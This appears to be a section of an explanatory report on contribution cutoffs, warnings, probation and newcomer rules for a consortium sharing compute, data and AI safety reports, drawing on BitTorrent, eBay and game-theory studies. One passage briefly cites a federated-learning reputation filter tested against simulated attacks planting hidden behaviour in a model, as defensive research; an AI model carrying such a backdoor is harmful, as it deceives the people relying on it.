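A fixed cutoff stays at one level, such as a score of 28.5. A ranked cutoff removes a set share of members, such as the bottom tenth, whatever they scored. An adjustable cutoff changes with conditions in the pool, so a compute consortium might lower it when machines are idle and raise it when a queue forms.

Like the WEF-Defense rule described earlier, a ranked cutoff removes someone even when everyone is honest. The table below shows the effect of removing the lowest-scoring tenth of the 100 members from the earlier example, where honest members score 60 on average and free-riders 30.

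| Free-riders among the 100 | Score needed to stay | Honest members removed | Free-riders removed | Best fixed cutoff if the errors cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.8 | 10 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 34.3 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 28.5 |
| 30 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 38.6 |

Under a ranked cutoff, the score a member needs to stay is highest when nobody is free-riding and falls as free-riding spreads, whereas the best fixed cutoff rises. If the consortium applied the ranked cutoff every year and admitted nobody new, fewer than half its original members would be left after seven years.

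Ranking does limit the damage from a year that lowers everyone's scores. Suppose nobody is free-riding, but a quiet year for incidents lowers every member's expected score by 20 points. A fixed cutoff of 28.5 would then remove 22 per cent of members instead of 2 per cent, while a ranked one would still remove 10 per cent. An adjustable cutoff that also fell by 20 points would remove only 2 per cent, but the consortium would have to know that the year had been quiet. If scores had fallen because everyone was holding back, lowering the cutoff would let members do so without penalty.

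Scores expressed as shares of the total cause a different problem, because they shift whenever a member joins or leaves. In Lyu and colleagues' scheme, one member's removal could make another fail, and a new arrival can do the same. Suppose ten members each contribute 10 units, so each has a 10 per cent share, and the cutoff is 6 per cent. If a large company joins and contributes 100 units, the pool doubles, but each original member's share drops to 5 per cent and all ten fail. If the company leaves, they all pass again. A consortium can avoid this by scoring the amounts members contribute rather than their shares.

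### How file-sharing communities enforce a ratio

BitTorrent distributes large files by cutting each one into pieces, which downloaders exchange with each other. Someone who has the whole file and stays online to upload it is called a seeder. Downloaders favour people who upload to them, which keeps the exchange going while a download lasts, but someone who already has the whole file gains nothing by staying online.

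Private BitTorrent communities try to fix this by tracking the ratio of each member's total uploads to its total downloads and setting a minimum. As Jia, Rahman and colleagues explain in *Systemic risk and user-level performance in private P2P communities*, a member that falls below the minimum first gets a warning, then loses the right to download or even its membership. Like the third of the four standards of contribution discussed earlier, the ratio compares what a member gives with what it uses.

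Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues, in *Public and private BitTorrent communities*, compared two open communities with three private ones in late 2009. They joined the groups sharing 444 newly published files and repeatedly contacted 508,269 users to see how much of a file each had.

| Community | Rule | Median download speed (kbps) | Median seeding time (hours) | Seeders per downloader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
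| The Pirate Bay (open) | None | 333 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| EZTV (open) | None | 294 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| TorrentLeech (private) | Ratio of 0.4 overall; also 0.4 or 24 hours' seeding for each file | 1,030 | 16.8 | 25.4 |
| PolishTracker (private) | Ratio of 0.55 overall; also 1.0 or 48 hours' seeding for each file | 1,331 | 20.2 | 63.8 |
| TVTorrents (private) | Credit from uploads must cover downloads | 1,362 | 17.9 | 104.5 |

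Median downloads were three to five times as fast in the private communities, and members seeded for much longer. The strictness of the rule made little difference to seeding time, so Meulpolder and colleagues concluded that having a ratio rule matters more than its exact terms. If that holds elsewhere, a consortium may not need to set its cutoff precisely, but the finding rests on three communities. All three admitted members only by invitation, and some private communities attract people who run machines solely for sharing files. The comparison can't separate the effect of the cutoff from that of admitting keener members with better connections.

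These communities still use ratios. According to *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* (Wicht, Tong and colleagues, 2025), members' own software reports their uploads, so members can inflate the figures, and moderators can look for fraud only afterwards. The paper proposes that the receiver sign a receipt for each piece of a file. In tests with typical piece sizes, this slowed transfers by less than 6 per cent. A consortium could ask recipients to confirm contributions in the same way, although two members could still collude by sending each other data that neither needs.

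### Why some members must fall below 1

Every byte that one member uploads is a byte that another member downloads, so total uploads equal total downloads. If rᵢ is member i's ratio, dᵢ is the amount it has downloaded and D is the total for everyone, then

Σ (dᵢ/D) × rᵢ = 1.

The average ratio, weighted by how much each member downloads, is therefore always 1. One member can have a ratio above 1 only if another has a ratio below 1. Suppose four members have each downloaded 100 gigabytes (GB), and two of them have uploaded 160 GB each. That leaves 80 GB of uploads for the other two. If they split it equally, each has a ratio of 0.4, however many hours they spent online offering files.

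A cutoff below 1 allows some members to have ratios above 1 without making others fail, but perhaps fewer than an administrator would expect. If everyone downloads the same amount and the cutoff is 0.7, at most 23 per cent of members can have a ratio of 2 before someone has to fail. With a cutoff of 0.25, the limit is 43 per cent.

Jia and colleagues found far more high ratios than this in CHDBits, a private community with a cutoff of 0.7. In May 2011, more than half its members had ratios above 2 and over 95 per cent were above the cutoff. Some members with low ratios may have downloaded much more than average, which would allow more of the other members to have high ratios. The community also ran "free leech" periods, when uploads earned credit but downloads didn't count against members. The figures may also exclude members who left with low ratios and include some false reports of uploads.

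A community can add credit by running free-leech periods or by giving new members a starting balance. A cutoff below 1 also creates credit, because it lets some members download more than they upload. If one member downloads 100 GB and uploads 70 GB, the other members together have uploaded 30 GB more than they have downloaded.

The same arithmetic would apply to a compute pool that required members to supply as many hours as they used, but not to a safety exchange that counted reports sent and read, because many members can read the same report.

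### Members who seed for years and stay poor

A low ratio may not mean that a member made little effort. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *User behaviors in private BitTorrent communities*, examined 24,633 public profiles from CHDBits. The median member had spent 1,100 days seeding and 70 days downloading. These totals count each file separately, so a member that seeded 110 files for 10 days each would have 1,100 days. Even members with ratios between 0.7 and 1, close to expulsion, had generally seeded for much longer than they had downloaded. Members' seeding time had little relation to how much they uploaded.

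The main reason seems to be that few people wanted the files. Of the 33,041 files with anyone online to share or download them, 79.9 per cent had no downloaders. Half of the rest had at least six seeders per downloader. The cutoff had encouraged so much seeding that many members couldn't find anyone to upload to, but they had to keep seeding to protect their ratios.

Slow connections probably contributed too. In an earlier report on CHDBits, *From user experience to strategies* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2011), 80 per cent of members with ratios below 1 uploaded at less than 20 kilobytes a second, while at least 40 per cent of those with ratios above 5 uploaded at more than 50. But the researchers calculated speed by dividing a member's total uploads by its seeding time, so waiting for a downloader lowers a member's measured speed just as a poor connection does. The figures don't separate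 the two effects.

A member who seeds for months on a slow connection is a legitimate low contributor. CHDBits also had members whom Jia and colleagues call gamers, who spent more time downloading than seeding and kept their ratios just high enough to stay. The ratio doesn't distinguish the two groups, but dividing seeding time by downloading time does. As with eBay's 2016 badge, measuring effort helps where measuring results is misleading, though members can easily accumulate seeding time by leaving a computer on.

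### The credit squeeze and DIME's free downloads

When a few members do most of the uploading, others may be unable to earn enough credit to keep downloading. Tribler's *BitTorrent or BitCrunch* (2009), by Hales and colleagues, calls this a credit squeeze. The researchers combined statistics from a private community with a simple simulation. According to a later summary in *Economics of BitTorrent Communities*, by Kash, Lai and colleagues, the community had a cutoff of 0.67, and a tenth of its users did most of each day's uploading over seven days. These data show how concentrated uploading was, but they are weaker evidence that other members tried to upload and couldn't, which Hales and colleagues explored mainly in the simulation.

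Kash and colleagues' own study covers DIME, a community of about 110,000 people who share recordings of live concerts. DIME's cutoff is only 0.25. It calculates each member's credit as

credit = 4 × uploads − downloads

and blocks further downloads when a member is more than 5 GB in debt. Each byte that passes between two members earns the uploader 4 units and costs the downloader 1, so every transfer adds 3 units to the total.

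In a snapshot from 2010, half the members had a ratio of at least 0.5, and 30 per cent had a ratio of at least 1. The number of members rose sharply at a ratio of 0.25, which suggests that some were doing the minimum. Many did more than the rule required, and DIME encouraged this by giving active members badges and extra privileges. A consortium that studied only its cutoff could overlook how much its members contribute for recognition.

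Most members with ratios below 0.25 had downloaded fairly little, and only 6.5 per cent of them, about 2,000 people, had downloaded more than 20 GB. Kash and colleagues infer that most low-ratio members are free-riders who will eventually donate money or leave. The study's other results suggest that some may have been newcomers who chose files poorly. Seeding a file earned far more credit in the first hours after someone posted it than a few days later. The median member who had joined within the past two weeks started downloading a file 96 hours after it appeared, compared with 11.3 hours for members who had joined more than 50 days earlier. Newcomers were therefore more likely to spend credit on files that would earn them little back.

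The researchers also observed 50 to 75 per cent more active downloads from 23 to 26 December 2010, when DIME stopped counting downloads against members, than in the days that followed. Downloads of files more than a week old rose by 60 to 70 per cent, and those of files over 60 days old nearly doubled, while downloads of new files hardly changed. Christmas might explain some of the increase, but holiday demand alone should have raised downloads of new files as well.

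The number of seeders barely changed during those four days, so the same people served many more downloads. DIME's members had been offering capacity that went unused because other members were saving credit. A strict ratio in a compute consortium could likewise discourage members from using idle machines.

### When a community has too little credit or too much

Hoarding can stop a community. Jia and colleagues compare this to a babysitting cooperative on Capitol Hill in Washington, where parents paid one another in coupons. At first most parents wanted to save their coupons, so they looked for chances to babysit and few went out. After the cooperative issued more coupons, most parents felt they had enough and didn't want to babysit.

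The researchers simulated both failures in a community of 1,000 members and 100 files, with nobody joining or leaving. Members had to keep a credit balance of at least zero, which is the same as a ratio of 1. Some started with enough credit to download one file, and the rest with none. Each member seeded only until it had enough credit for its next download.

| Members given starting credit | Data exchanged, compared with the best run | Outcome |
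|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | Nobody can afford to download |
| 30% | 22% | Exchange continues |
| 50% | 78% | Exchange continues |
| 70% | 97% | Exchange continues |
| 80% | 59% on average | Continues in some runs, stops in others |
| 90% | 0.1% | Nobody stays to seed |

Jia and colleagues call the failure in the first row a crunch and the one in the last row a crash. The best result occurs close to the point where the community begins to crash, and a small increase in credit can stop all exchange.

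In runs with a ratio cutoff of 0.7, some members kept seeding until they reached a ratio of 2. When 10 per cent of members did this, the community crashed because the others created more credit than the savers absorbed. With 30 or 40 per cent it did well, and with 50 per cent it had a credit crunch. A community could therefore fail under an unchanged cutoff if its members became more or less inclined to save.

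In every period, the adjustable rule proposed by Jia and colleagues takes into account how much credit members have, how much they can still earn from current downloads, and whether the remaining seeders will leave before anyone replaces them. If a crunch is coming, downloads become free while uploads still earn credit. If a crash is coming, uploads stop earning credit while downloads still use it up. The nominal cutoff stays the same, but free downloads help a member stay above it much as a lower cutoff would.

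The rule kept the community going in every run without hoarders, including those that started with credit for 10 or 90 per cent of members. When 1 per cent of members hoarded credit, the rule still prevented a crunch, but members exchanged very little data. Members might also learn to wait for free periods. Jia and colleagues suggest charging half price instead of nothing, which would weaken that incentive.

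They also tested gentler adjustments in a simulation that allowed new members to join. Under the ordinary ratio rule, members with a quarter of the upload speed had to seed about four times as long as the others. Three of the changes could help these slower members:

- Count uploads by members with low ratios up to twice, which in effect lowers the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.35 for the poorest members.
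- Let a member download again after it has seeded for a set time, even if its ratio is still too low. The required time is the file's size divided by the member's upload speed.
- Charge less for files with many seeders. A file with five seeders for each downloader costs a fifth of the usual price, and no file costs less than a tenth.

All three reduced the gap between slow and fast members, from hundreds of periods of seeding to tens when 30 per cent of members were hoarders. The price change worked best overall. It cut seeding times by a factor of about a thousand, although downloads became slower because fewer idle seeders were available.

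How much of this applies to a consortium depends on how it calculates reputation. A lifetime ratio rewards hoarding credit. A member that has uploaded 1,000 GB and downloaded 500 GB can download over 900 GB more, without uploading anything, before its ratio falls to 0.7. The running score described earlier prevents this because it keeps only 80 per cent of last month's value. A member that had steadily contributed 20 a month and then stopped would fall below a cutoff of 6 in the sixth month.

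The simulations also assume that all members except the hoarders share only to earn credit. DIME has kept going with a much lower cutoff and a formula that creates credit with every transfer, perhaps because its members care about their standing and about concert recordings. The model is better evidence that a fixed cutoff can fail as conditions change than of the exact point at which a real community would fail.

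### What happened when eBay raised its bar

In September 2009, seven years before the redesign discussed earlier, eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that was harder to earn. Powersellers already needed 98 per cent positive feedback and a minimum volume of sales. To get the new badge, they also needed at least 100 sales worth a total of $3,000 over the previous year, with very few low ratings or complaints. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 per cent to 4 per cent.

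Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, studied the effects in about 400 product categories. The new requirements were the same in every category, but when the researchers applied them to sellers' records from the month before the change, the share of badge holders who would lose the badge ranged from under 10 per cent to 50 per cent across categories. They then compared how outcomes changed in the more and less affected categories, which removes lasting differences between categories and trends common to all of eBay. They measured quality as the share of a seller's transactions that received positive feedback, so transactions without feedback counted against the seller.

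For each additional 10 per cent of badge holders who lost the badge, a category had about 1.2 per cent more entrants over the first three months, but this effect had disappeared by the second half of the year. The entrants' average quality also rose, and that effect lasted. However, 87 per cent of the entrants were existing eBay sellers moving into a new category.

The researchers' model predicts more entrants at both extremes of quality. Very good sellers benefit because the badge now sets them apart from average ones. Many decent sellers have lost the badge, so buyers see its absence as less of a bad sign, which helps very poor sellers. In an interview for the AEA's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a summary of the published study, Hui says that a higher bar brings in more very low-quality sellers. The 2019 draft has weaker evidence for this than for the effect on very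 good sellers. Quality rose clearly among the top two tenths of entrants, but the changes among the bottom tenths were too small to distinguish from chance.

Raising the cutoff for the badge led few existing sellers to improve. In the first six months, only the sellers who had lost the badge clearly improved as a group, and that improvement came from those who regained it within three months. Those who stayed without it didn't noticeably improve during that time. A higher cutoff seems to motivate members just below it who can reach it, and to have much less effect on the rest.

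Losing the badge was costly, but estimates of the cost vary. In an earlier draft, *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018), the prices of sellers who lost the badge fell by about 5 per cent within a month, compared with those of sellers who had never had it. Their market share fell by about 16 per cent, though that estimate was less certain. The 2019 draft puts the relative fall in prices at about 1 per cent after one month and 3 per cent after three. It also estimates that buyers gained about 2 per cent on average, based on how far winning bids in auctions exceeded the prices paid.

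The finding about sellers near the cutoff probably applies best to a consortium. It suggests that a member just below a new cutoff might improve if it had time to recover before losing access. Recovery would be harder after exclusion because, unlike a seller without a badge, who could keep selling and build a better record, an excluded member can't improve its score unless the consortium still accepts its contributions.

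The effects on entry and prices carry over less well, because they depend on buyers using the badge to judge sellers they don't know. Elfenbein and colleagues (2015), in *Market structure, reputation and the value of quality certification*, found that eBay's badge raised demand more for sellers with shorter records. Members of an AI consortium are usually known organisations, so others can judge them by more than a badge. Exclusion harms them mainly by taking away their access to the pool, a loss eBay's sellers never faced.

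eBay could also afford to discourage some average sellers, because it had many others. Hui told the AEA that a ride-hailing company might do better with a lower bar, since passengers need an adequate driver more than an outstanding one. A compute pool is in a similar position if it needs many ordinary machines. A safety exchange with six members has even more reason to be careful, because there may be nobody to replace a member it excludes.

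## Warnings, probation, newcomers and return

A consortium that can't easily replace its members has good reason to warn a low scorer before excluding it, and to let it return afterwards. How well this works depends partly on how quickly the score changes.

### How much one empty quarter counts

The running score described earlier gives the latest period a weight of 20 per cent. A consortium that updates its scores every quarter could choose any weight w:

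new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × latest contribution.

As before, the cutoff is 6, and an honest member with a score of 10 has nothing to report for one quarter. If the weight w is 0.2, the member stays, but if w is 0.5, its score falls to 5 and it is expelled. With any w above 0.4, a single empty quarter is enough for expulsion.

| Weight on the latest quarter | Score after one empty quarter | Empty quarter in a row that brings exclusion | Full quarters a newcomer needs to climb from 0 to 6 |
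|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | Fifth | 9 |
| 0.2 | 8 | Third | 5 |
| 0.3 | 7 | Second | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | First | 2 |

With a weight of 0.1, the same leniency lets a free-rider take from the pool for a whole year before it is removed after a fifth quarter without contributions.

A slow-moving score also disadvantages newcomers. With a weight of 0.2, even a newcomer that starts at zero and contributes fully needs five quarters to reach the cutoff, so a consortium that applied the cutoff from the first day would expel every newcomer. It could instead average only the quarters a newcomer has served, but a newcomer that contributed nothing in its first quarter would then score zero.

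Good conduct also has to count for less as it ages, because a lifetime average, such as a lifetime upload ratio, would let a member stop contributing and keep its standing. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated a file-sharing network in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, in which members could turn traitor by building up a good record and then exploiting it. When members judged each other on their full history, cooperation held for about 600 rounds, until one member turned traitor. Others saw it prosper and copied it, and cooperation collapsed. When members counted only recent conduct, they detected traitors quickly and cooperation stayed high.

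The weight given to a member's old reputation can differ for good and bad results. In the 2026 scheme by Bouchiha and Blanc, the coordinator compares a member's result after each training task with the average reputation of all members. The old reputation keeps a large weight if the result is at least as high as that average and a smaller weight if it is lower, so members gain trust slowly and lose it quickly.

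For example, suppose a member's old reputation has a weight of 0.9 after a good result and 0.5 after a bad one. If a member with a reputation of 0.8 gets one result of 0.2, its reputation falls to 0.5, and it then needs 11 results of 0.8 to get back to the group average of 0.7. With a weight of 0.9 in both cases, the bad result would have cut its reputation only to 0.74.

Unequal weights make a free-rider's occasional good result count for less, but they also magnify the effect of the filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly gives an honest member 0.2 on one task in ten and 0.8 on the rest, the member's reputation averages 0.74 with equal weights and 0.59 with unequal ones.

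Errors of that size may be rare over a whole task. In simulated attacks that planted hidden behaviour in the model, the filter wrongly rejected 22 to 26 per cent of honest updates in a typical round. But a task lasts many rounds, and by the end, the scores built up within it averaged about 0.8 for honest members and less than 0.1 for attackers. Bouchiha and Blanc don't report testing whether unequal weights improve on equal ones.

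### Graded scores and good-or-bad labels

In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues studied a group with no central scorer. Each member keeps its own score for every other member, from −R to +R, and treats anyone at or above a cutoff of 0 as good.

Each round randomly pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor can help at a cost c, which gives the recipient a larger benefit b. Each of the other members sees the donor's choice with probability q and mistakes help for refusal, or refusal for help, with probability ε. Observers then raise or lower the donor's score by one, according to a shared norm. The norm depends on whether the observer considers the donor and recipient good or bad, because refusing a known free-rider is different from refusing an honest member.

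If members use only the labels "good" and "bad", one misreading can spread. Suppose Ben helps someone, but Ana misreads what he did and labels him bad. When Ana next refuses to help Ben, everyone who still thinks well of him counts that refusal against her. Members can split into camps that regard each other as bad, even though they all follow the same norm.

With graded scores, the first misreading lowers Ben's score by one point, and Ana will probably still regard him as good. In a simplified calculation where observers misread 5 per cent of acts, a label that depends only on the latest act will be wrong about a reliable helper 5 per cent of the time. A score that runs from −5 to 5 would put the same helper below 0 about once in 47 million observations.

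Grading, like extra months of evidence, helps much less when low scores have a lasting cause. An honest member that can show a contribution on only 55 per cent of occasions would be below the cutoff 21 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent of the time if it can show one on only 40 per cent of occasions.

Graded scores also work only with suitable norms. Schmid and colleagues tested eight that earlier research had found to sustain cooperation when everyone sees the same accurate record. All eight meet four conditions:

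- a good member that helps another good member stays in good standing;
- refusing to help a good member counts against the one that refuses;
- a good member can refuse a bad one without losing its standing;
- a bad member can recover by helping a good one.

When records are private and contain errors, a norm must also never reward a bad member for refusing another bad member. Otherwise free-riders improve their scores by refusing one another. Four of the eight norms meet this condition.

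In the main simulations, members of groups of 50 could imitate others with higher payoffs, including those who always helped or never did. The recipient of help gained five times what the helper lost, and observers misread 5 per cent of acts. With scores from −5 to 5, members used three of the four norms more than 80 per cent of the time and the fourth almost 70 per cent. With simple labels, only one norm did comparably well. The three best norms kept cooperation above 80 per cent even when observers misread 10 per cent of acts.

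A reputation scale somewhat narrower than −5 to 5 produced more cooperation, because on a wider scale a free-rider with a high score takes longer to fall below the cutoff. Moving the cutoff from −2 to 4 barely changed the results.

A consortium with one central score avoids the disagreements that cause most of the problems in this model, so it should gain less from grading. It can still use the third condition. A score that counts only what members give would penalise a member for properly withholding data from a suspended member.

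### The case for a mild first response

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, sometimes for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she observed that the groups whose systems lasted tended to punish first offences lightly and keep heavy penalties for serious or repeated ones. In some Japanese villages, a guard might settle for a little cash or sake from someone caught breaking the rules of the common land, while a persistent offender risked ostracism or even banishment.

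Ostrom argued that most people will follow such rules as long as they believe others do too. A small penalty shows the offender that someone noticed and reassures everyone else that monitoring works. A large penalty may cause lasting resentment if the offender broke the rule in an emergency.

This reasoning applies to a consortium only if some low scores are due to mistakes or bad luck, the consortium is likely to catch a repeat offence, and members stay long enough for a later penalty to matter.

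In the earlier example with 90 honest members and 10 free-riders, a cutoff of 28.5 applied every month removes about 18 honest members a year through bad luck. Suppose instead that a first failure brings only a warning, and a second within 12 months brings exclusion. An honest member then has about a 2 per cent chance of exclusion in a year, so the consortium expects to lose fewer than two. Free-riders last 4.3 months on average instead of 2.2. Keeping about 16 more honest members a year seems worth the two extra months, and the rule is simpler to explain than a sequential test.

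The warning helps the hospital much less. Its score averages about 35 but would fall below 28.5 in a third of months, and it would have a 94 per cent chance of failing twice in a year. But the first warning would give the consortium a reason to ask why the hospital's score was so low before it lost access.

Graduated penalties do little about hidden near misses, even if the later steps are severe, because a member that hides its near misses will probably never get a first warning.

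### Whether free-riders profit from the delay

Each warning gives a free-rider more time in the pool, but a three-month exclusion can still make free-riding unprofitable. In the four-member game, a member gains 5 units a round by withholding and loses 10 a round while excluded. If each round is one month, it gains about 22 units from 4.3 months of withholding and loses 30 from a three-month exclusion.

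A cleverer free-rider could withhold until its first warning and then contribute until the warning expires. It would withhold for about two months in every 14. The consortium could reduce this share further by keeping warnings on file longer.

*Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result. In its model, groups of five play an average of ten rounds. Each round, contributors put 1 unit each into a pool, which is tripled and divided among those present. Some contributors, called excluders, also pay to monitor the group and to remove free-riders in a set round.

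A free-rider among four contributors earns 2.4 units a round until it is removed. If it contributed, it would earn 2 units in each of the ten rounds. Free-riding therefore earns more than contributing only if removal comes in the tenth round.

Removal must be faster than that for cooperation to start among free-riders. A lone excluder in a group with four free-riders has to support them until it removes them, and then has the pool to itself. With the costs that Liu and colleagues chose, this is profitable if removal happens by the eighth round, but everyone ends up free-riding if it happens in the ninth.

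Even early exclusion doesn't produce steady cooperation. As in Sasaki and Uchida's model, contributors that leave the monitoring to others do better than excluders and replace them. Once few excluders remain, free-riders return, excluders drive them out, and the cycle repeats. Contributors are most common when exclusion is immediate.

*The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines leniency towards groups. In its simulation, 3,600 players on a grid play in overlapping groups with their neighbours. Each player has a reputation between 0 and 20, which rises by one when the player contributes and falls by one when the player doesn't. An outside institution fines free-riders only in groups whose average reputation is below a cutoff, so a free-rider with reputable neighbours escapes the fine.

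When the pool multiplied contributions by 2.5, cooperation survived only with fines. Raising the cutoff, which exposes more groups to fines, increased cooperation. The simulations therefore favour less tolerance, despite the paper's title. The model also makes cooperation more likely because players copy those with good reputations as well as those with high payoffs. When players gave reputation enough weight, everyone cooperated whatever the cutoff.

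A fast or wide response does well in both models partly because they leave out its main drawback, which is that contributors can be punished by mistake. Liu and colleagues' excluders never remove a contributor, and the institution in the grid model never fines one. The results are good reason to limit delay, but they don't justify skipping the warning when scores are noisy. The exclusion model also assumes a rival pool, in which those who remain get larger shares.

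Some offences warrant a penalty without a prior warning. When a member publishes other firms' confidential vulnerability reports, the damage is already done, and the evidence may leave little doubt. Ostrom's principle allows for this because it bases penalties on the seriousness of an offence as well as its frequency.

### What happens when an excluded member returns

Most experiments on exclusion make it permanent or fix its length. In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, Solda and Villeval (2020) varied the length and observed how people behaved when they came back.

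Groups of four played 20 rounds. Each round began with 20 units per active member in a common account, and each member could withdraw up to 20. Every unit left in the account gave each member 0.4 units. If all four withdrew nothing, each earned 32, but a member who withdrew 20 when the others withdrew nothing earned 44. Two votes were enough to exclude a member, who then received only 10 units a round. Exclusion lasted one round in some groups and three in others. In a third set of groups, members voted on the length, up to three rounds.

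Members excluded those who took the most, and punished repeat offenders more often and more severely. When the experimenters fixed the length of an exclusion, people returning after three rounds cooperated more than those returning after one. When the group chose the length, this advantage was smaller. But short exclusions led to less retaliation than long ones, especially when the group had chosen the length. Solda and Villeval suggest that people saw a short exclusion as a sign of goodwill when they knew the group could have imposed a longer one.

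This is some evidence for a fixed length if a consortium cares most about compliance, and for letting members choose a milder penalty if it fears retaliation. Retaliation may be a greater concern in a safety exchange, where a resentful member can quietly stop sharing what it finds. But everyone in the experiment had the means to leave the account alone, so we can learn little from the result about members excluded for having too little to give.

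*Ostracism and Theft in Heterogeneous Groups* (Baier, Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez, 2021), a later experiment, comes closer to that case. In teams of four, each member divided ten tokens per round between producing income and stealing from the others. Some members were less productive than others. A purely selfish member would use eight tokens to steal if less productive and five if more productive. Two votes excluded a member for one round.

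Returning members of both types stole less than before. They also voted more often to exclude others, and this retaliation came mainly from the less productive members. Baier and colleagues found that people who had been excluded once were more likely to be excluded again, even after accounting for other differences between members, and they interpret this as stigma.

A running score can create the same problem without any prejudice. The member with a weight of 0.2 lost access after three empty quarters, when its score was 5.12. If the consortium excludes it for three more quarters and records each as zero, it returns with a score of 2.6. It then needs three quarters of full contributions to reach the cutoff of 6, so the first review would exclude it again even if it had contributed everything it could. If the consortium instead froze the score during exclusion, the same contribution would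 raise it to 6.1, just enough to pass that review.

The consortium would do better to put a returning member on probation and judge it only on what it has contributed since its return. The consortium can still keep the old offence on file and use it to set the length of any later exclusion. A returning free-rider then has a reason to contribute, and an honest member is no longer penalised for quarters in which it had no chance to contribute.

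### Newcomers and cheap identities

Fresh starts are risky if members can reset their own records. Such a reset, known as whitewashing, benefits a member with a bad record whenever newcomers get a better score or better treatment than that member does. An open network can prevent this by treating newcomers no better than its worst members, but honest newcomers then suffer too.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that some of this loss is unavoidable. In its model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and everyone can see the record attached to each name. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. A fraction α of players leaves each round, newcomers replace them, and players occasionally cheat by accident.

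If names are permanent, players can cooperate with every newcomer and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. Nearly everyone then cooperates. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer and avoid punishment. Players can discourage this by making newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that newcomers cooperate even though established players sometimes take advantage of them. A cheater who changes names has to go through this again.

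As accidents become rare, the average payoff under this rule approaches

1 − α/(2 − α).

If a tenth of players leave each round, the group loses about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would give it, rising to about 14 per cent if a quarter leave. Friedman and Resnick show that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where accidents happen. Distrusting newcomers only after someone has cheated would help little, because in a large group somebody defects by accident in almost every round. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2006) similarly finds that penalising all newcomers does serious harm only when turnover is high.

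An entry fee could replace the dues, but it may shut out poorer members. Suppose α is 0.1, so a cooperative player can expect to earn about 10 over its lifetime, and cheating once gains 1. If a rich player feels each unit of a fee a hundredth as much as a poor player does, the fee must be at least 100 to deter the rich player from cheating. The poor player would not join, because it would have to pay 100 for a membership worth about 10. A compute pool that required a large deposit could lose its small universities and still not deter a big company from cheating.

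A network can also treat each newcomer according to how recent newcomers behaved. In the file-sharing simulations by Feldman and colleagues, some free-riders changed identity after every transaction. Cooperation failed completely when members always helped strangers. Always refusing them worked when everyone shared records, but failed when members knew only their own dealings. Helping strangers in proportion to how much recent strangers had given compared with what they had taken worked in both cases, unless turnover was very high. An honest newcomer could still get little help because free-riders had arrived just before it.

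*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021) describes a federated learning scheme in which members start with a score of 0 and the system raises any negative score to 0 before the next round. Even a member with the worst record therefore gains nothing by rejoining under a new identity. The model's manager randomly discards some updates from low scorers, but newcomers can still build a reputation from the updates it accepts. Inactive members eventually lose their advantage, because the system scales down everyone's score when an active member's score rises above 1.

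Whitewashing, or rejoining under a new name to escape a bad record, may be easier in Bouchiha and Blanc's scheme. The scheme gives a member's old reputation more weight as the member completes more tasks, so an early result almost replaces a newcomer's reputation. A member that needs 11 good tasks to repair its record might do better to rejoin and complete one or two, if the scheme lets it in.

These dangers are real for an open computing pool, where anyone can connect a machine under a new account, but they matter much less for a consortium of named organisations. A company that has signed a membership agreement can't easily return as a stranger, and the consortium can count subsidiaries and acquired firms as part of the same member. For people who need anonymity, Friedman and Resnick propose a similar arrangement in which a trusted intermediary issues each person one permanent pseudonym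 and never reveals who holds it. If identities are fixed in either way, the consortium can trust newcomers from the start.

A consortium's founding members should start above the cutoff. Schmid and colleagues found that two of their four successful norms never produced cooperation if everyone began with a bad score, because with no good members to help, nobody could earn a better score.

### An easier tier below full membership

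A consortium may know little about how much a new member can contribute, so it could offer partial access during probation, with requirements that don't depend on a long record. In *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, Hui, Liu and Zhang (2023) studied a field experiment in which a large online marketplace made a similar change. It added a certification tier that was less demanding than its top tier and depended less on a seller's history.

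Demand rose for good sellers who were new to the market. The new tier also encouraged them to improve their quality, and they became more likely to reach the top tier later. But established sellers who found high standards costly reduced their effort and gave up the top tier for the easier one. Whether sellers made more effort overall depended on how much a market's certification requirements relied on past sales.

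A middle tier could help a small university or a new laboratory in the same way, but it could also tempt some full members to contribute less. The temptation should be weaker if middle-tier members go without something those full members value, such as priority in a compute queue. Safety warnings are harder to restrict, because delaying one to a middle-tier member could leave its users exposed.

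## How the cutoff should differ for compute, data and safety information

The harm from each kind of error depends on the resource, and so do the available responses milder than exclusion. A member at the back of a compute queue still gets something useful, but a safety warning that arrives late may be worthless. A cutoff that suits a computing cluster could therefore be badly wrong for a safety exchange.

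### Compute depends on the queue

The cutoff for compute should be higher when the cluster is busy than when it has idle machines. On a full cluster, a free-rider delays other members' jobs, and wrongly excluding a member can do less harm than it seems. The small university from earlier lends the pool 4 processors and uses 12. If the consortium wrongly excludes it from a full cluster, the university loses the use of 8 processors and the other members gain 8. The mistake is unfair, and wasteful if the university's work was worth more than the work that replaces it, but the machines stay busy. If the cluster has idle machines, the university still loses 8 processors but nobody gains them, and keeping a free-rider would do almost no harm.

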